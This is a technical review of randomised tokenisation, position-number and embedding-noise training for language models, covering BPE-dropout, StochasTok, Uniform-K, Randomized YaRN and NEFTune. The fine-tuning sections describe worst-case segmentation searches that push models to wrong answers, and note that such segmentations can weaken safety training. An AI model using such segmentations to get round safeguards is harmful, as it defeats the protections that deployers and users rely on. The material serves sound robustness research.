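Using dropout in both stages worked best on average, and it helped more with less pretraining text. The gains were 2.9 points on XNLI and 2.1 on PAWS-X with 100 MB of text, but 1.3 and 0.5 with 1 GB. Models pretrained on 1 GB of English plus 100 MB of another language gained 1.6 points on XNLI and 0.8 on PAWS-X. Dropout in pretraining improved name-finding by 1.1 points in Kiswahili and 0.7 in isiXhosa.

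Dropout in fine-tuning alone was less reliable. With 100 MB of French, it lowered the PAWS-X score from 77.1 to 74.9, while dropout in both stages raised the score to 80.9. When Visser and colleagues cut the PAWS-X training set to a tenth of its size, models with dropout only in fine-tuning did worse than models without any. They suggest that a small fine-tuning set has too few examples for a canonically pretrained model to adapt to the new segmentations. With larger fine-tuning sets, the disadvantage disappeared.

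Contrary to the overall pattern, the German model with 100 MB and the French model with 1 GB both did best on PAWS-X with no dropout. All the tests used clean text, so they measure how well the models generalise rather than how they handle damaged inputs.

Visser and colleagues also tested one explanation for why dropout helps, which is that it sometimes cuts words at meaningful boundaries, as in un-relat-ed. They sampled 2,000 segmentations per word and compared the cuts with MorphyNet, a database of word structure. On average, the random cuts matched the true boundaries only slightly better than ordinary BPE. Some segmentations were much better, but many of these appeared in less than 5% of the samples, so they would rarely occur in a small fine-tuning set.

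They then replaced a quarter of the eligible words in fine-tuning with versions split at the true boundaries. This improved models pretrained without dropout by 0.40% on PAWS-X and 0.58% on XNLI, but models pretrained with dropout by only 0.13% and 0.14%. A smaller gain is expected if dropout had already exposed those models to such segmentations. However, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they support this explanation only weakly.

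### Training with several vocabulary sizes

Another way to vary segmentation is to change the vocabulary size. A BPE merge table has a fixed order, so a tokeniser that applies only the first part of it produces smaller pieces, which keep the token IDs they have in the full vocabulary. Koutsiaris (2026), in *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share*, used a table with a full size of 32,768 and two shortened versions of 8,192 and 2,048. For each training passage, the program picked one of the three sizes at random, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

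Koutsiaris measured the result in bits per byte, the total log loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. This avoids the main problem with perplexity because the length in bytes is the same for every segmentation, but it still scores only one segmentation of each text.

| Training | Full vocabulary (32,768) | Smallest vocabulary (2,048) |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary only | baseline | 2.3748 bits per byte |
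| BPE-dropout | 1.40% worse | 1.9271 bits per byte |
| Three vocabulary sizes | 3.44% worse | 1.4609 bits per byte |

BPE-dropout performs better with the full vocabulary, but the model trained with three vocabulary sizes performs much better with the smallest one, because it was trained on exactly this kind of segmentation. BPE-dropout could in principle produce the same segmentation, but only very rarely. This fits the theory's third prediction, that protection depends on which variations appear in training.

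Training with several vocabulary sizes hurts performance more on the full vocabulary, mainly because the model trains on it less. The loss was 1.3333 bits per byte when all the training passages used the full vocabulary, 1.3818 when half did and 1.4228 when a third did. Koutsiaris expects the gap to shrink towards zero if the model gets as much text at each size as a specialised model would, but has not tested this. Marking which passages BPE-dropout had altered changed the loss by only 0.03%, presumably because the model could already detect the changes from the tokens.

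Training with three vocabulary sizes also helped with typos. With either of the larger vocabularies, the model lost about 4 points less to typos than a model trained only with that vocabulary. Switching the same model from the full vocabulary to the smallest made a larger difference, of 12.5 to 15.4 points, but this includes the benefit of reading smaller pieces, so the 4 points are a better estimate of the effect of the random training. Koutsiaris gives no typo results for BPE-dropout.

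The networks had only 3.1 or 10.6 million parameters, excluding the embeddings and output layer, and were trained on 200 million tokens. The comparison with BPE-dropout was also not among the five claims Koutsiaris registered in advance. The two percentages are therefore a rough guide to the penalty in a larger model.

### The price in clean performance

The BERT results match the theory's first prediction, that the benefit on clean inputs shrinks as the training set grows. An earlier Polish model, HerBERT, also fits this pattern. Visser and colleagues note that its developers pretrained it with BPE-dropout on about 1.7 billion tokens and found no statistically significant gain. Koutsiaris's models went through their text only about once, and BPE-dropout made their predictions on clean text slightly worse. But these experiments also differ in model type and noise strength, so the amount of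 data may not explain the whole difference.

Experiments with random token replacement isolate the effect of repetition better. They replace some input tokens with random ones on each pass through the data but leave the prediction targets unchanged. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on repeated passes over the same 75 million tokens. Without random tokens, the model's loss on new text fell to 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing 15% of the tokens lowered the minimum loss to 3.841, which the model reached after 28 passes. Rates of 5% and 30% helped less, which agrees with the prediction that an intermediate replacement rate works best.

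Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, separated the benefit of replacement from its harm by using artificial text whose lowest possible loss they knew. With abundant data, replacement raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 per token. When data was scarce and repeated many times, replacement reduced the later rise in loss by about 60%, except on very predictable text. Replacement raised the loss from the start but helped only once the model began to memorise. This is the same trade-off between bias and variability as in the one-weight example of noisy training.

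Random segmentation, unlike token replacement, destroys no information, so any drop in quality it causes need not be permanent. But pretraining for next-token prediction cannot easily randomise the input alone, because each token is first a target and then an input. Random segmentation in pretraining therefore resembles translation with dropout on both the source and target sides, which reduced quality on the largest training set. Steger and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can avoid this by randomising the segmentation of the question and keeping that of the answer canonical.

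The loss in performance from random segmentation during pretraining seems to depend mainly on how strong the randomisation is. At α = 0.1, Sims and colleagues found no visible loss on benchmarks, but a small loss would be hard to detect because models this small score close to chance on some of them. Koutsiaris's 1.40% loss with BPE-dropout is also modest. At α = 0.5, the loss of several points on benchmarks is hard to justify unless a system will often receive heavily split text. Models trained on little text may lose nothing, since light dropout improved most of their scores on clean inputs. With plentiful text, a short final stage of pretraining with StochasTok looks like the option with the least downside, but Sims and colleagues tested it only on spelling questions and did not report its effect on general benchmarks.

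## Random segmentation during fine-tuning, tested on random and worst-case segmentations

Randomising segmentation during fine-tuning takes less compute than doing so during pretraining, and the answers can keep their canonical segmentation. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned several existing models this way and tested them on both random and worst-case segmentations. Their main model was a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, which Meta had pretrained in the usual way.

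The questions came from Language Game, a multiple-choice set about spelling and word length that Sims and colleagues had used to study StochasTok. One question is which of the words "no", "hard", "by" and "happen" ends with "o". The training set had 10,000 questions, each in ten random segmentations. These segmentations were fixed rather than redrawn during training, but in the image experiments described earlier, a few stored versions were enough to produce large gains.

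To save computation, Steger and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of them. The correction to a table of weights is the product of two thin tables. They used rank 8, so the correction to a 1,000-by-1,000 table would have 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

During testing, the model received a question in some segmentation and assigned a probability to each answer option in canonical form. The option with the highest probability counted as its answer. The test had 500 questions, each in ten random segmentations.

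### Four samplers

StochasTok, the method from the previous section, repeatedly splits one token into two. Steger and colleagues point out two weaknesses.

StochasTok favours some segmentations over others with the same number of pieces. Suppose it has split a word into two pieces, and one can be split further in only one way and the other in four. StochasTok picks each piece half the time, so the single split has a probability of 50% and each of the other four has 12.5%, although all five produce three pieces.

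StochasTok also cannot produce some segmentations. For example, re, vol and ution are all in the vocabulary and together spell "revolution". But StochasTok splits one token into two at each step, so it would first have to produce either revol and ution or re and volution, and neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

StochasTok-Uni removes both weaknesses within each canonical token. It draws the number of splits for each token with the same probabilities as StochasTok, then chooses with equal probability among all segmentations of that token with that many splits. If "revolution" gets two splits, re, vol, ution is as likely as any other three-piece segmentation.

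The splits still tend to cluster. Once StochasTok has split a token, that token takes up more positions in the sequence, so the next split is more likely to land in it. With three tokens and two splits, both splits land in the same token half the time, compared with a third if each split chose a token independently. StochasTok-Uni copies this pattern.

Uniform-K fixes only the total amount of splitting in the whole text and chooses with equal probability among all segmentations with that amount. Long tokens get more of the splits because they can be segmented in more ways. The pieces can cross the boundaries between canonical tokens. If a tokeniser splits "pantry" into "pan" and "try", Uniform-K could produce "pant", "r" and "y", provided "pant" is in the vocabulary. A whole question has too many segmentations to list, so the sampler uses a compact diagram in which segmentations share their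 common parts.

The fourth sampler, Uniform, makes every segmentation of the text equally likely, with no limit on the number of splits. Most segmentations of a long word consist of very short pieces, so Uniform usually produces these. If every string were in the vocabulary, Uniform would cut each gap between letters half the time. On average, a ten-letter word would then have 5.5 pieces and stay whole once in 512 draws. Bauwens, Kaczér and de Lhoneux (2025), in *GRaMPa*, criticise uniform sampling for this tendency and propose a sampler that takes token length into account.

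### Random test segmentations

The main random test drew its segmentations from Uniform, so it split the questions much more heavily than most training schemes did. The last column gives the percentage-point change in accuracy when the same questions were segmented this way. As before, α is the number of splits divided by the number of canonical tokens.

| Fine-tuning | α | Canonical questions | Change on random segmentations |
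|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8% | +2.8 |

Random fine-tuning did not visibly reduce accuracy on canonically segmented questions. That accuracy ranged from 92.8% to 96.2% across all samplers and settings, and with 500 questions, chance alone can move a score by about two points.

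StochasTok with α = 0.1 cut the loss by about 60%, even though it adds only one split for every ten tokens, far fewer than Uniform does. The training evidently carried over to much more heavily split questions. With α = 0.5 the loss almost disappeared.

The choice of sampler made a clear difference only at α = 0.1, where Uniform-K did best. Some of its advantage may come from spreading splits over more tokens rather than from sampling more evenly. At α = 0.5, StochasTok had already closed the gap, so a better sampler had little left to improve.

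The 2.8-point gain in the last row is surprising because the model did better on randomly split questions than on canonical ones. The task probably explains this. Splitting "no" into n and o makes its last letter a separate token, which makes the question easier for a model that can read the pieces. Random segmentation doesn't help in this way on ordinary questions, so the Language Game results may overstate how well fine-tuning on random segmentations would work on other tasks.

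Steger and colleagues also found improvements with GPT-2 XL, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with one billion. In these tests they used StochasTok instead of Uniform to generate the random segmentations. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama's, so its result shows that the effect doesn't depend on one tokeniser.

### Worst-case segmentations

For the worst-case test, a search picks the segmentation that most favours a wrong answer. This lowered the accuracy of the canonically fine-tuned Llama model from 94% to 6.1%. That is well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, because for most questions the search found a segmentation that led the model to a particular wrong answer.

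After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, accuracy under the same search was 69.6%, a very large improvement. Ten segmentations per question are a tiny fraction of those available to the search, so the model must have learned something general about reading split words rather than memorising harmless versions of each question.

At its two higher settings, Uniform-K removed practically all of the loss on random segmentations, but the search still found a harmful segmentation for about a quarter of the questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. The theory in the second section would lead us to expect this remaining gap between the average and the worst case.

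The true worst case may be lower than 69.6%. Steger and colleagues used the same family of searches in all their tests, and stronger versions generally found more failures.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether outsiders can choose the segmentation, and closed commercial services usually don't let them. Where they can, non-canonical segmentations can cause wrong answers, and earlier work found that they can also weaken a model's safety training.

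### Wider support or more even sampling

StochasTok-Uni samples more evenly than StochasTok and covers more segmentations, so comparing the two cannot show which change helps. Steger and colleagues therefore built two intermediate samplers. One added three-way splits to StochasTok, which covered more segmentations but left the sampling uneven. The other restricted StochasTok-Uni to the segmentations that StochasTok can reach, which made the sampling more even than StochasTok's without covering more segmentations.

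Against the weakest search, the models trained with each sampler did equally well. Against stronger searches, the models trained with wider support were more robust, and sampling more evenly over the same support did not significantly improve robustness. The pattern was the same on CUTE, the spelling and letter-editing tasks from the previous section, but the differences were smaller.

This agrees with the theory's prediction that training protects mainly against the perturbations it includes. It also suggests that the more uniform samplers in the main experiment made models more robust because they had wider support. Steger and colleagues attributed the improvement to the uniformity itself.

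Support in the strict sense cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a sampler may be able to produce a segmentation but do so too rarely to matter in ten draws. BPE-dropout has this problem. On the 15-word sentence from the previous section, it added an average of 3 splits with p = 0.25 (range 0 to 14) and 53 with p = 0.75 (range 29 to 78). Its strength also depends on the text and on the tokeniser's merge table, so no value of p corresponds to a particular α.

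Fine-tuning with BPE-dropout made both the Llama and the Qwen model more robust to random and worst-case segmentations than canonical fine-tuning did. Steger and colleagues report that the more uniform samplers did as well as BPE-dropout or better at roughly comparable strengths. Since the strengths don't match exactly, this is weak evidence that BPE-dropout is worse.

The pretraining results of Koutsiaris suggest choosing a fine-tuning sampler by how far the expected test segmentations are from canonical text.

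### Adding random pretraining

A small model pretrained with StochasTok loses much of its robustness if it is then fine-tuned only on canonically segmented text, as described in the previous section. Steger and colleagues also tried random segmentation in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The table gives the accuracy of their 50-million-parameter model on CUTE, where random fine-tuning used Uniform-K at α = 1.

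| Pretraining | Canonical fine-tuning: clean | Canonical fine-tuning: worst case | Random fine-tuning: clean | Random fine-tuning: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 62% | 7% | 74% | 43% |
| StochasTok, α = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 82% | 62% |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | 79% | 21% | 86% | 71% |

Random fine-tuning alone gave much more protection than random pretraining alone, with 43% accuracy under attack against 27% at best. Using both worked better still. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the improvement under attack. With random fine-tuning, the canonically pretrained model kept 58% of its clean accuracy under attack, and the model pretrained with α = 0.5 kept 83%.

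When the search started from a random segmentation, the three worst-case scores after fine-tuning on random segmentations fell to 38%, 58% and 67%, still far above those of the models fine-tuned on canonical segmentations.

The samplers differed less on CUTE than on Language Game. After canonical pretraining and fine-tuning with α = 0.5, the models scored 31% with StochasTok and 32% with either StochasTok-Uni or Uniform-K. At α = 0.1, Uniform-K scored 11% and the other two scored 14%. Whether and how strongly the segmentation was randomised mattered far more than which of the three samplers was used.

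Pretraining with random segmentation also raised clean accuracy on CUTE, which tests knowledge of spelling. On general benchmarks, however, the same pretraining with α = 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by several points, so the method in the bottom row of the table has a drawback that CUTE doesn't measure.

### What the theorem proves

Steger and colleagues back their experiments with a theorem about a simplified transformer with one layer. It gives an upper limit on how far a change of segmentation can move the model's output:

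γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k

Here k is the largest edit distance the opponent may use. W is the embedding table, and ‖W‖ measures how much it can stretch its input. d is the number of entries in each embedding, and the factor containing d is close to 1 in any realistic model. C₁ and C₂ depend on the sizes of the other weights, including the attention and feed-forward weights.

The proof traces how a change in the input tokens passes through the model. It represents each token as a column with a 1 in the row for that token and zeros elsewhere. Swapping one token moves its column by a distance of √2, so swapping k tokens moves the whole input by at most √(2k). The embedding table can stretch this distance by a factor of at most ‖W‖, and the remaining factors in the bound limit how much the rest of the model can stretch it.

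Steger and colleagues take the theorem as support for random training, which they describe as smoothing the embedding space. But the formula doesn't include the segmentations used in training. Two models with equally large weights have the same limit, even if one trained on many segmentations and the other only on canonical text. The value of k doesn't distinguish them either, because it describes the opponent rather than the training. They would also need to show that random training makes the weights smaller, but they report no measurements of this.

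The proof also has a gap where it deals with splits. It assumes that each edit replaces one token with another in the same position, but a split adds a token and shifts all the later ones.

If the first token of a 100-token question is split in two, the paper's edit distance is k = 2, because it counts inserted tokens. According to the proof, the input then changes by at most √4 = 2. But the split also moves each of the other 99 tokens to the next column. With an empty column added to the shorter version for comparison, all 101 columns may differ, and the change can be as large as √201, or about 14. The stated limit is therefore too low for ordinary splits, by a factor of about seven in this example.

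There is a smaller inconsistency in C₁. In the proof, one of its terms has the number of tokens in the text as a factor, but this factor is missing from the theorem. Restoring it makes the limit weaker for longer texts.

A corrected theorem could be true and useful, but it would not settle whether random training helps, so the case for random fine-tuning depends on the experiments. An upper limit can be far above the changes that actually occur, and a model with a higher limit may still be more robust.

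### Distances between internal representations

A more direct check is to measure how much the model's hidden states change with the segmentation. Steger and colleagues took the 1,000 most common English words and drew 50 uniformly random segmentations of each. At every layer of the Llama model, they compared the hidden state at the last token of the split word with the state for the canonical segmentation. They scaled both states to length one to compare only their directions.

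Random fine-tuning on Language Game reduced these distances compared with the original model, especially in the deeper layers, but canonical fine-tuning did not. This fits the variance formula from the second section, since having more similar hidden states is one way for a model to give the same answer to different versions of a question.

Ordinary pretraining already brings the hidden states for random segmentations closer together in most layers, and Jain and colleagues found the same for prompts with typos. Fine-tuning on random segmentations seems to continue this process. The two sets of distances are not directly comparable, because Jain and colleagues did not scale the hidden states to the same length.

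The distances are averages over random segmentations, while a worst-case attack depends on the few that move the hidden state furthest, so smaller distances do not prove robustness to an opponent. Steger and colleagues also report no comparison with the distances between different words. If fine-tuning had moved all the words closer together, the distances would shrink even if the model were no better at recognising split words. The higher test scores make this unlikely to be the full explanation, but the distances alone cannot rule it out.

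### Random segmentations in the prompt

A model can also learn a task from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Steger and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) ten solved examples before each question and tested whether randomly segmenting the examples made the model more robust. In the table, Uniform produces the random segmentations of both questions and examples.

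| Benchmark | Canonical question, canonical examples | Random question, canonical examples | Random question, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Game | 83.9% | 70.3% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 78.1% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| COPA | 92.0% | 84.6% | 87.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.3% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| HellaSwag | 54.8% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| PIQA | 81.4% | 79.5% | 80.4% |
| SocialIQA | 52.4% | 45.1% | 49.8% |

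Randomly segmented examples helped a great deal on Language Game, but much less on the six general benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the model lost 5.6 points on average when only the question was randomly segmented, and the examples recovered 2.3 of those points. They could also hurt ordinary use, since they lowered accuracy on canonically segmented CommonsenseQA questions from 68.3% to 62.3%. Examples segmented by StochasTok with α = 1 recovered slightly less on the general benchmarks, 1.6 points, but hardly affected accuracy on canonical segmentations.

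The effect was larger under attack. With five canonical examples, the search lowered accuracy on Language Game from 83.8% to 18.8%. With five examples segmented by StochasTok, the model scored 89.2% on canonical questions and 50.4% under attack. Steger and colleagues call this mild robustness, but a gain of more than 30 points from five examples seems substantial. They tested this only on Language Game, the task where splitting words can itself help.

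### Why the loss is larger than in general tests

A loss of 29.8 points seems hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' finding that the best general model they tested keeps 93.4% of its performance on random segmentations. The results for the larger Llama model help explain the difference.

With canonical examples in the prompt, that model kept about 92% of its accuracy on the six general benchmarks when the question was randomly segmented, which agrees well with the earlier tests. On Language Game it kept only 84%, so questions about letters seem more sensitive to segmentation even without fine-tuning. The small fine-tuned model kept 68%.

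The remaining difference could come from the smaller model, the fine-tuning, or both. Steger and colleagues cite an earlier argument that fine-tuning on a small, carefully prepared set of canonical text makes a model more vulnerable. Their distance measurements don't clearly support this, because canonical fine-tuning left the hidden states about as sensitive to segmentation as before. The model may instead have learned to answer the questions in a way that works only with canonical tokens, without changing how it represents words.

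The 29.8-point figure comes from a small model on an unusually sensitive task, and a large model answering general questions would lose much less.

### A later test on science questions

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* also includes a fine-tuning experiment, a useful independent check although it does not repeat the original set-up. The experiment trained low-rank adapters, apparently for Qwen3-8B, on 1,116 English science questions and tested the result in 27 languages. It used several copies of each training question, either all canonical or a mix of canonical, random and letter-by-letter versions. In the last row of the table, the random versions ranged systematically from the canonical length to three times that length.

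| Fine-tuning | Canonical | Random | Letter by letter | Accuracy lost on random segmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 20 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.3% |
| 20 mixed copies | 81.5% | 74.6% | 68.7% | 8.7% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies of varied length | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

Training on varied segmentations raised accuracy on random segmentations by about one point compared with training on canonical copies. It didn't make the model less sensitive to segmentation than it was before fine-tuning. Canonical fine-tuning increased the share of accuracy lost from 8.5% to more than 9%, and training on varied segmentations mostly prevented that increase.

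The study describes this as effective mitigation, which seems too strong. It also credits varied segmentation with the improvement from one copy to ten, but the figures it cites are for training on canonical copies, where accuracy on canonical questions rose from 79.2% to 81.1%. A simpler explanation is that ten identical copies give the model ten times as much training, since they add no variety.

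Several differences could explain why the benefit was so much smaller than on Language Game. The model had less accuracy to recover, and its training questions were all in English while the test covered 27 languages. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, was 40 times lower than in the Llama experiment, so the adapters may have changed the model too little to make it more robust. The experiment did not include a worst-case test, so no other group has checked the larger of the two benefits on Language Game.

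Steger and colleagues recommend random segmentation for fine-tuning in general, saying that it improves robustness and requires no extra computation when the model is in use. Their evidence supports this for small models that answer questions about letters, and for systems where an opponent can choose the segmentation, but it is weaker for other uses. All their tests use multiple-choice questions, and the largest model they fine-tuned, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters. The work was still a preprint when they summarised it on their laboratory's website in August 2026.

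Their fine-tuning tests also changed only the segmentation, not the letters. It is therefore still unknown whether random fine-tuning helps a general language model with misspelt text, as BPE-dropout did in translation. Its effect on longer written answers is also unknown. There, a model has to keep producing canonical text after reading a question with non-canonical segmentation.

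## Random position numbers and noisy embeddings in transformers

Random segmentation changes which tokens a model receives. Two other schemes keep the tokens and randomise either the position numbers attached to them or the embeddings that represent them. Random position numbers are meant to help a model handle texts longer than any it trained on. Noisy embeddings are meant to improve a chat model's answers, and some developers also use them hoping to make the model more robust.

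### Why longer texts cause trouble

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information through attention. Older transformers turn each token's position number into a list of numbers and add that list to the token's embedding. Many newer ones use rotary encoding (RoPE), which takes the lists of numbers that attention compares and rotates each one by an angle that depends on its token's position. The result of the comparison then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

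Suppose a model was trained only on texts of up to 40 tokens. In a text of 500 tokens, position numbers 41 to 500 are new to it. Rotary encoding doesn't avoid the problem, because the largest distance in training was 39 and the new text has distances of up to 499. Transformers fail on long inputs even in tasks as simple as repeating a string, and Ruoss and colleagues (2023) linked this failure to such unfamiliar values in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*.

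*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) adds that combinations of token and position matter too, since a familiar token at an unfamiliar position is also a new input. Training on longer texts would help, but the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length.

### Drawing position numbers at random

Ruoss and colleagues instead give short texts large position numbers. At each training step, the program draws a different number between 1 and 2,048 for each token in the text, sorts the numbers, and assigns them to the tokens in order. A text of five tokens might get the numbers 3, 17, 40, 88 and 131 one time and 12, 340, 701, 702 and 1,950 the next. Over many steps, training covers the whole range.

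Sorting the random position numbers keeps the tokens in order, so the correct answer is the same for every numbering. By the variance formula from the second section, training therefore penalises a model whose output depends on which numbers are drawn. Renumbering also leaves the tokens to be predicted unchanged, whereas random segmentation in pretraining changes them.

The experiments covered 15 algorithmic tasks and about 6,000 models, which were trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. Random position numbers raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. Each accuracy is the best of 30 runs, from ten random starting points and three learning rates, so the results show what a transformer can learn this way rather than how a typical run performs.

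Accuracy stayed close to chance on three tasks: binary multiplication, square roots, and parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of ones. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the symbols, so a model could solve it while ignoring positions. Something other than unfamiliar position numbers must therefore be limiting accuracy on parity.

Long texts also remain outside the support of the training scheme, even though training covers every position number in them. Forty tokens spread over 2,048 position numbers are about 50 apart on average, while 500 tokens are about four apart. A 40-token training text typically has three gaps that small, so the model trains on individual small gaps but never on hundreds in a row.

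### Fractions instead of whole numbers

Whole-number positions require choosing a maximum in advance, and the old problem returns when a text has more tokens than that. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) removed this limit by drawing positions as real numbers between 0 and 1,000. At test time, the positions are evenly spaced over the same range, so they are closer together in a longer text.

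On a copying task, a model trained this way was right about 80% of the time on inputs twice as long as those in training. A model without any position encoding was right only about 20% of the time on inputs 1.5 times as long as those in training. This is a strong comparison because, according to *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026), earlier work had found that leaving out position encoding was best for longer inputs. Shimizu and colleagues also tried the whole-number scheme and found that the model learned more slowly with it.

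They then drew the training positions from a bell curve centred on the middle of the range instead of uniformly, and accuracy on longer copying inputs fell from 83.7% to 0%. It recovered to 81.9% when the test positions followed the same bell curve. A bell curve can produce any position in the range, but most draws fall near the middle, so evenly spaced positions were too rare in training to be of use. Rare segmentations also seemed to occur too seldom in fine-tuning to be of use.

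The benefit for ordinary language is less clear. Shimizu and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters on web text and tested them on seven benchmarks. On questions longer than the training window, random positions raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 35.8%. Almost nine-tenths of that gain came from two benchmarks whose questions have only two possible answers. On one of them, WinoGrande, the score rose from 46.2% to 50.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

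### Random positions in larger models

Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, tested random positions on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method, Randomized YaRN, draws random positions during fine-tuning and encodes them with YaRN, a widely used way to stretch rotary encoding. YaRN slows some of the rotations, so that positions in a long text produce angles closer to those in the original training. The range from which positions are drawn grows with each pass through the data.

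The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. BABILong questions require combining three facts scattered through a long passage. In MRCR, the model must find the right part of a long conversation.

| Fine-tuning | BABILong, up to 8,000 tokens | BABILong, 128,000 | MRCR, 4,000–8,000 | MRCR, 64,000–128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 63.0 | 99.8 | 31.7 |
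| Random positions | 82.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 52.8 |
| YaRN | 90.5 | 67.2 | 89.1 | 44.1 |
| Randomized YaRN | 91.4 | 83.9 | 96.0 | 68.8 |

Random positions alone lowered scores by 12 to 18 points on texts of familiar length. They helped at the greatest lengths, but ordinary fine-tuning was 7 to 11 points better on BABILong texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. The gain at 128,000 tokens may not be entirely due to the random positions, because only the model trained with them used YaRN at test time.

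The loss on short texts is understandable, because the model learned in pretraining that neighbouring tokens have consecutive numbers, and random gaps break that pattern. The numbers still show the order of the tokens, but determining whether two tokens are adjacent now requires checking that no other token has a number between theirs.

Comparing YaRN with Randomized YaRN is fairer, since both models used the stretched encoding in training and testing. Randomisation added 16.7 points on BABILong at 128,000 tokens and did not lower scores on short texts. With Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-14B, the gains at that length were 9.5 and 5.9 points, and scores on short texts fell by at most 1.8 points. Gradually widening the range accounts for some of the benefit. Without it, Randomized YaRN's average on the longer MRCR texts fell from 72.7 to 66.5.

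Gains were smaller on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents. Randomized YaRN scored 41.2% against 39.7% for YaRN with Qwen2.5-7B, and 37.1% against 32.7% with Olmo3-7B. The training sets were small, with 60 examples for MRCR and 116 for LongBench v2. Developers with enough resources usually extend a model's range by training it further on long texts, and Mehta and colleagues did not compare their method with such training at large scale. Random positions currently look like a useful addition for someone who has only short training examples and needs a model to read much longer texts.

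### Adding noise to embeddings

NEFTune is much closer to the noise of classical theory. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added fresh random noise to the token embeddings at every step of instruction tuning:

noisy embedding = embedding + (α/√(L·d)) · u

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, d is the number of entries in each embedding, and u is a list of independent random numbers, uniform between −1 and 1. The strength α was 5, 10 or 15. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has d = 4,096, so with α = 5 and a text of 100 tokens, the factor is 5/640 and no entry changes by more than 0.008. In a text four times as long, the maximum change is half that. The overall size of the noise across the whole text is always about α/√3.

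Jain, Chiang and colleagues took this scaling from work on adversarial perturbations, but it also makes sense in Bishop's analysis. Each entry's noise has variance α²/(3Ld). The Tikhonov penalty multiplies this variance by the sum of the squared slopes over all L·d entries, which gives α²/3 times the average squared slope. The penalty therefore doesn't grow merely because a text is longer. The same holds for the log loss that language models use.

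In 5,200 training examples, noise with α up to 15 never changed which token an embedding was closest to.

### Better answers or longer answers?

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. The table shows the win rate and average answer length, in characters, for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after fine-tuning on four instruction sets.

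| Instruction set | Win rate: ordinary | Win rate: NEFTune | Length: ordinary | Length: NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The 35-point gain on Alpaca, judged by GPT-4, made the method well known, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the gain fell to 14 points on Alpaca, and from 9 points to 5 on Evol-Instruct. Human judges, who were the paper's own authors, also preferred NEFTune. In a blind comparison of 140 pairs of answers, they chose NEFTune 88 times and the ordinary model 30 times, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, NEFTune won 75% of the time, compared with 93% when GPT-4 judged the same kind of comparison.

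NEFTune's answers were longer in every case, and both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of length from the noise's other effects. Their model trained on Alpaca won 32.4% of comparisons when trained without noise and 62.0% when trained with it. Asking the model trained without noise for a long and comprehensive answer raised its win rate to 48.0%. Preventing it from stopping early made its answers as long as NEFTune's, but raised its win rate only to 38.6%.

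These controls show that length alone is not enough, but they don't show how much it contributes. A model that cannot stop will pad its answer, so its output is a poor substitute for an answer that is long because it has more content. The requested long answers averaged only 621 characters, compared with NEFTune's 1,058, yet closed about half the gap. Comparing noise levels gives better evidence. On Evol-Instruct, raising α from 5 to 10 lengthened the answers by another 20% but slightly lowered the win rate.

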